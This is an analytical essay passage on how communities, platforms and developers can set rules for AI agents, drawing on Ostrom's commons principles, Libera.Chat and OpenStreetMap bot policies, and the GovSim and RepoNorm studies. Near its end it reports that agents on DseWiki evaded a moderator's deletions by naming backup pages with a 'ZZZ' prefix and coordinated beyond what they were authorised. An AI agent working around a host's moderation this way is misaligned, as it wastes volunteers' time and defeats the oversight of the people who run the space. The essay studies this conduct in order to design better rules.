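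A cap on unreviewed work, like DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests, adjusts to the pace of review. If reviewers go on holiday, contributors who reach the cap have to wait until they return. The cap also limits the backlog, but with 100 operators, a cap of three still allows 300 open changes. People's work takes up 12 of the 20 daily reviews, which leaves eight for the agents, so each agent's change would wait about 37 days (300 ÷ 8 = 37.5). If everybody joined the same queue, people would wait just as long. A project with that many operators would need a lower cap for agents or a separate queue for people. It would also need to limit the size of each change, since an operator with one place left may be tempted to combine five patches into one. On a wiki, where edits appear immediately, the software would have to track which ones somebody had checked.

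Limits can also rise as a contributor's record improves. In the 2008 discussion, an editor named Franamax proposed three levels of limits for Wikipedia's bots. A new bot would get a fixed number of trial edits, most approved bots would get ten edits a minute, and a few with very wide support, such as the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot, would be limited only by server load. Franamax dropped the idea after Carl replied that it wasn't necessary. Tiered limits make more sense for agents than for these bots, because an agent's trial reveals less about how it will behave later.

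The record should show accepted work and not simply account age, as Simpson's example shows. It should also come from the same kind of space. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), a bot flag on any Wikimedia wiki exempts an account from the new API limits on all of them. That is reasonable for server load, but a small wiki's approval of a link-fixing bot would be weak evidence that the bot can edit articles elsewhere. To avoid shutting out newcomers, a project can allow them one open change at a time and raise the cap after it accepts a few.

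Charging fees is a better way to handle the load agents put on servers than the load they put on reviewers. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts* describes a service for companies that use Wikimedia's content heavily, with 5,000 free requests a month on one of its interfaces. The Wikimedia Foundation can spend the income from paying customers on more servers. Buying more of volunteers' attention is much harder, because they may not want to review agents' work at any price.

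A project could ask for a refundable $10 deposit with each change and keep the money only if the change was careless. This would discourage careless operators but not those whose agents send large numbers of decent changes, because they would get their money back while still using up review time. A nonrefundable fee would discourage both, but $10 means much more to a student correcting a typo than to a company with 100 agents. The project could charge only for agents' work, though that would again reward operators who hid their agents. Any deposits it kept should go to someone other than the reviewers, who would otherwise profit from refusing changes.

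## Who should set the rules for agents, and can agents follow them?

A cap on pull requests works only if somebody has the authority to set it and the agents' operators heed it. The people who look after a shared space are best placed to decide what it accepts, because they know the work and deal with the consequences of mistakes. But they can act only on the accounts they see, so they need help from the platforms that host these spaces and the companies that develop agents. Agents follow more of a project's rules when somebody has collected them in advance, though they still miss many.

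### Ostrom's principles, applied to agents

Hardin thought herders would ruin their pasture unless somebody outside the group imposed rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied fishers, farmers and foresters who had made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. She first spent weeks reading cases to find particular rules that the successful groups shared, but couldn't find any. The groups did share more general features, which she published in 1990 as eight design principles and reviewed in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009).

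Michael Cox compared the principles with 33 studies by other researchers. He found that 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly, and one strongly contradicted them. That is decent support, but the studies covered forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries, where people generally expect to need the resource again next year. An AI agent may have no such stake. It can also be copied, may keep no record of earlier sanctions, and can leave without losing anything.

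A group with clear boundaries knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Agents make it hard to define a single member, because an operator can start a hundred copies almost as easily as one. A community that admits agents should therefore treat each operator as one member and count all of that operator's agents together.

Outsiders also have to know about the boundary. Maps and tourist brochures clearly showed the borders of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, but almost 80% of the farmers surveyed in one community in its buffer zone knew nothing about the reserve or its borders. Agent operators may know just as little about a wiki's rules.

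In lasting groups, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them. Ostrom argues that this works because local people notice when conditions change and are more willing to follow rules they consider fair. These reasons are a poor argument for letting agents vote, since whoever made the most copies would win. MusicBrainz's *Code of Conduct for Bots* bars bots from voting on changes to that music database. Operators can speak for their agents, but the community has good reason to give more weight to people who will still be there next year.

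Monitoring matters too. In a study of 130 forests cited in Ostrom's chapter, local people with recognised harvesting rights were more likely to watch what others took, and the forests were in better condition where they did. Monitoring catches cheats and reassures people who will follow a rule only as long as others do. It probably reassures human contributors more than agents. MusicBrainz limits bots to 1,000 edits a day so that anyone who wants to can check them all, although at 30 seconds an edit that would take more than eight hours.

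Groups that last also have quick, easy ways to settle disputes, because people can honestly interpret the same rule differently. A community can keep its procedure easy to use without being flooded with disputes from agents if it requires operators to bring disputes themselves, as with appeals against refused work.

The remaining principle that bears directly on agents, graduated sanctions, is the hardest to apply. Under it, penalties start small and grow if the person keeps breaking the rules.

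### What does a sanction act on?

Ostrom, who had studied police forces for 15 years, knew the theory that a penalty must outweigh what offenders expect to gain. In many of the self-governing groups, the first penalty was far too small for that. Offenders mainly learned from it that somebody had noticed, and everyone else saw that the group was enforcing the rule.

OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, has an unusually mild first penalty. The block lasts zero hours and ends once the user has read a message. Clifford Snow, of the map's Data Working Group, used one after a contributor made automated edits without following the rules. His message told the contributor to document such edits, discuss them, give the community time to respond (typically two weeks) and use a separate account. He did not propose undoing the edits. In another case, a user had to read a message before editing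 again because at least two people had tried to contact them about large-scale edits, some plainly wrong.

A message about a project's rules works on a person because they will probably remember it the next day. An agent may read it, apologise and start its next session without any memory of it. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* that language models retain nothing between interactions and that some agent software only simulates memory. Simulated memory may be enough here, since an agent that saves the note "this project refuses automated patches" and reads it before its next task will stay away. But its operator can delete the note, and a new copy of the agent may never receive it.

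Severe penalties also fail because an agent with a new account has no reputation to lose, and a ban leaves its model, its instructions and its operator's aims unchanged. It can resume the same task elsewhere within minutes. Blocking it is still worthwhile because that stops the account's edits, but a block can't be expected to deter the next account.

Lenient penalties are easier to exploit when an operator runs many copies of an agent. Suppose a community issues a warning for the first offence, a day's block for the second and a permanent ban for the third. If an operator runs 20 agents, each on its own account, the agents can commit 60 offences before the community has banned them all. If the community counts offences against the operator instead, it can stop all 20 agents after the third offence.

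A sanction therefore has to reach somebody who will remember it and has something to lose. Usually this is the operator, who can correct the agent's instructions or switch it off, and who may want to run other agents on the same site later. The developer is a better target when agents with many unconnected operators make the same mistake, because a change to the model or the software around it could correct all of them at once. On DseWiki, OpenAI was both operator and developer.

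### What communities can decide

OpenStreetMap's *Automated Edits code of conduct* covers any edits that nobody reviews individually, whether a bot makes them or a person uses find-and-replace. Contributors must explain publicly who is making the changes, why, and how the program chooses what to change. They must then discuss the plan with the mappers it affects, who may all live in one town. They should start with a small number of edits and keep the data needed to undo them. They must also leave a mapper's work alone if that mapper asks.

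The best argument for letting communities write such rules is that they know things outsiders would miss. On OpenStreetMap, the label "playground=swingy" looks like a misspelling of "swing", but the mapper may have meant "springy", a different piece of equipment. The code exempts blatant typos from discussion but advises anyone with the slightest doubt to ask first. It also rules out blanket approval for vague tasks such as fixing misspelled labels, which would exclude many of the broad instructions people give to agents.

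Community rules can also be obscure or hard to satisfy. In a mailing-list post, *Automated edits code of conduct*, Gillet (2016) complained that new contributors had to accept OpenStreetMap's general terms but never saw the separate code for automated edits. There also seemed to have been no vote on the code. Matthijs Melissen said it was nearly impossible to follow because it required consensus. In a reply with the same title, Ramm (2016) quoted a 2014 version under which contributors needed no formal vote but were to change or drop a plan that met significant objection, even from a minority.

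Ramm's reply leaves contributors to guess which minorities are significant. The current code is more helpful because it suggests exempting the objectors' edits or area. Gillet's complaint about visibility matters more for agents, because operators can hardly obey a rule they don't know exists. A community could fix this by showing the rule to everyone who creates an account or connects a program.

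Libera.Chat's experience suggests that publishing a rule isn't always enough. Libera.Chat is a volunteer-run chat network for open-source projects. Its messages scroll away, so it is only loosely a shared space, but its channels also have hosts who must deal with strangers' bots. It used to rely on Libera.Chat's informal guidelines, which allowed language models and asked people to disclose them. moonmoon (2026), in *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026*, records a unanimous vote for binding rules:

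- A bot can't be its own administrator or administer other bots. At least one human administrator must be reachable on the network.
- A bot may not join a channel without the permission of the people who run it, and the bot's administrator must ask for that permission without using a language model.
- Channels exclude language models by default. If a channel admits a bot that uses one, the administrator or another willing person must be present too.
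- Everyone must assume that such a bot may do anything its software allows, whatever its instructions say.

The last rule is the most useful of the four for other communities, because staff can ask whether an agent's software can join channels on its own, even though they can't tell from its instructions how it will behave.

By July, operators were still connecting agents that ran on OpenClaw and a program called Hermes. Some may not have known the rules, but according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), several had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't apply to their software. Those present at the meeting decided against naming the forbidden programs in the policy because they believed that agents and their operators tend to assume that anything missing from a list of examples is exempt.

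That worry is reasonable, though a list clearly marked as incomplete might have helped operators who were honestly confused. Those at the meeting chose to update the network's help page instead. Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* now explains that the policy excludes connections through which a language model could take actions that no human initiated. Operators can check any program against this description, including future ones.

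The network has since added a setting that lets a bot mark itself as one, and another that keeps marked bots out of a channel unless they've been invited, according to *New And Upcoming Features*, a notice by She. A bot that doesn't mark itself can still get in, and the mark doesn't identify the person responsible for the bot. Libera.Chat's *Network policies* also let each channel's community add its own rules to the network's. Ostrom found similar layers of rules in large irrigation systems, where the rules for dividing water between main branches may differ from those for farmers along one channel.

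### What platforms and developers can add

A platform such as GitHub or Reddit hosts many communities, so it may be able to detect that twenty accounts have the same operator when no single project could. It can also enforce a cap through its software rather than ask people to respect one. It could give projects a standard place to publish their rules for agents, so that operators don't have to search a website, a contributors' guide and a chat channel each time.

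But platforms know less about the work and have interests of their own. GitHub offers an agent that opens pull requests, so it might treat its own agent more leniently than a competitor's. Pattison and colleagues are especially concerned about platforms that use security as an excuse to shut out rivals. They think a restriction should serve its stated aim, use the least restrictive means, and do more good than harm. They report that platforms often block agents secretly, and they favour laws requiring platforms to disclose their restrictions.

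Libera.Chat's policy is a good test of these principles because it excludes an agent that could wander into other channels even if the agent never has. Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions based on a credible mechanism of harm but not on speculation. The policy probably meets that standard, because people at the July meeting cited agents that had already caused trouble for the people running them. It also allows for milder cases, since a channel can invite a language-model bot whose software can't wander.

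A developer's rules can apply wherever its models are used, even on a dormant wiki with no moderator, and one correction can reach every operator. The largest developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to look for ways to do a task that limit side effects, especially harmful or irreversible ones. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic expects Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

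These instructions are sensible, but they leave the hardest part, deciding what counts as a side effect, to the model's judgement. An agent may not count reviewers' time, because a maintainer can close an unwanted pull request with one click. Developers could easily add reviewers' time to the examples in their specifications.

Developers also have weaknesses as rule-makers. They earn money from people who use agents, while the volunteers who clean up afterwards may not be customers. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), operators can retrain the model to remove restraints. A specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. OpenAI had already published a specification when its agents filled DseWiki.

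Each community should probably decide whether it wants agents and for what work. Platforms can publish those decisions in a standard form and enforce the ones that depend on linking accounts. Developers can make their agents look for the rules before acting and stay out of communities that exclude them.

### Can language models share a lake?

An agent that finds a rule still has to follow it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language models could restrain themselves when sharing a resource that could run out. In one scenario, five copies of a model shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what the others had caught, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended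 for good.

At 100 tons, the agents can catch 50 tons between them, or 10 each, because the 50 tons they leave will double back to 100. If each catches 12 tons instead, the stock shrinks quickly:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Fish after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tons | 60 tons | 40 tons | 80 tons |
| 2 | 80 tons | 60 tons | 20 tons | 40 tons |
| 3 | 40 tons | 40 tons | None | None |

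The researchers also tested a shared pasture and a river that factories polluted, using the same arithmetic. The resource lasted for 12 months in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, the best model, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 7% with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with most of the other models, and the smallest models ruined every resource in the first month.

Those models are now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The more interesting result is that letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Ostrom's chapter describes a similar pattern in laboratory experiments where people overused a shared resource when they acted anonymously and couldn't communicate, but not when they could talk face to face.

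Agents also did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which returned to the same three scenarios, gives the wording. The prompt told agents that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and it gave them the amount. It therefore did some of the arithmetic for them as well as appealing to fairness. This is encouraging for rule writers, because a rule such as "at most three open pull requests" also spares an agent from working out how much a project can handle.

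The researchers then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it. A rebuke can change an agent's behaviour during a session, but this doesn't show that the change would last into the next one.

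### Can agents find and follow a project's rules?

Most projects spread their rules across a contributors' guide, configuration files, and habits that a newcomer has to infer from the code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a system that collects these rules before an agent starts work.

RepoNorm's language model extracts stated rules from the project's documents and settings. It also looks for patterns in the code and searches for counterexamples to them. In Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates, several functions that pick one item from a list return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm might start with the rule that every function that turns a list into one value should do this. But the function that adds up a list returns zero when the list is empty, so RepoNorm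 narrows the rule to functions that pick an item. If the current code is inconclusive, RepoNorm checks the project's history. It then gives agents the accepted rules with their exceptions and evidence.

He and colleagues tested three models on 121 programming tasks from six Python projects, with and without RepoNorm's rules. The agents could read the project's own files either way. The researchers marked the results against a separate list of 160 rules they had compiled. These covered how the program should behave as well as accompanying work, such as writing tests, updating documentation or recording the change in a log.

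| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on accompanying work, without RepoNorm | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Compliance on accompanying work, with RepoNorm | 49.2% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Compliance on program behaviour, without RepoNorm | 96.5% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Compliance on program behaviour, with RepoNorm | 96.0% | 93.8% | 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed every test and rule, without RepoNorm | 4 of 121 | 3 of 121 | 1 of 121 |
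| Tasks that passed every test and rule, with RepoNorm | 10 of 121 | 6 of 121 | 2 of 121 |

The agents already followed most rules about behaviour, partly because getting a program to work often requires following them. RepoNorm helped them with the accompanying work, but even the best model still missed about half of it. In one Jinja task, an agent without RepoNorm passed all 171 functional checks but left out the log entry that the contributors' guide requires. A maintainer would have had to notice this and ask for a correction.

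Giving agents ordinary machine-written documentation instead did not consistently improve compliance. He and colleagues suggest that such documentation explains how a project works but leaves the agent to infer its obligations. RepoNorm states them explicitly. It also required processing about a third more text during coding, which the operator pays for.

Many of the remaining failures may have come from missing rules. RepoNorm's default package fully covered only 35 of the 160 rules on the researchers' list. A more permissive version covered 84, but only 75% of its entries were entirely correct, compared with 86% in the default package. A wrong rule can waste a maintainer's time too, so a project would do better to write down its important rules itself. In another study, cited by He and colleagues, agents generally followed the instruction files they were given, but this didn't consistently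 help them complete tasks.

The three models are fast and inexpensive, so stronger agents might do better, and each model attempted each task only once. More importantly, the tasks were set up as if the project wanted a patch, so they didn't test whether an agent would stay away from a project that bans agents, stop at three open requests or accept a refusal. Obeying a rule against unsupervised agents means giving up the task, not just doing a little more work as with a rule about log entries.

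Dam and colleagues propose checking such prohibitions outside the language model. Their design would compare an agent's goals, plans and actions with a list of obligations and prohibitions, and reject any that broke one. They have not yet tested how well this works. Simple limits hardly need a new design, since ordinary software can count open pull requests and block a fourth.

### Rules that help agents and rules that protect hosts

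The agents on DseWiki formed conventions that no one had assigned. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares them to people in a disaster, who turn to whatever means of communication still works and improvise rules for using it. During the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, for example, Twitter users started with several hashtags and settled on one after emergency responders coordinated. The agents also had a convention of putting "ZZZ" at the start of backup pages' names, which meant the moderator, who deleted pages in alphabetical order, would reach them last.

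Simon doesn't claim that these were established social rules. Showing that would require a systematic study of how many agents followed them and what happened when others didn't. The comparison with disasters is generous to the agents, because few people object when earthquake victims find another way to send messages, whereas OpenAI had restricted its agents on purpose. Simon's other comparison, with Israelis who used WhatsApp to get around a military gag order, is closer because that restriction was also deliberate.

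Simon's most useful point is that a group can coordinate well and still go beyond what it is authorised to do. Agents have a reason to adopt a shared page prefix without enforcement, because it helps them. But when they leave a deleted page deleted, they lose their messages and only the moderator benefits, so agents that are good at inventing their own rules can still be poor at following their host's.

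The moderator's deletions resembled the mild first sanctions Ostrom describes, but the agents worked around them. Such sanctions work on people who want to stay on good terms with their neighbours. The agents were trying to finish a timed task and had no evident need for the moderator's goodwill afterwards.

GovSim doesn't test this situation. Its agents need the lake again next month, so even a selfish agent benefits from restraint if it plans ahead. The agents on DseWiki used up somebody else's time and would not be there when it ran out. An agent could manage the simulated lake perfectly and still post its own notices on a stranger's wiki without regard for the people who maintain it.

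Libera.Chat's policy forbids anyone without staff permission from using the network to pass information between bots if people aren't meant to read it. DseWiki could have adopted the same rule, but one moderator could not have enforced it against thousands of names. OpenAI could have enforced it, because it controlled the agents' access to the internet.
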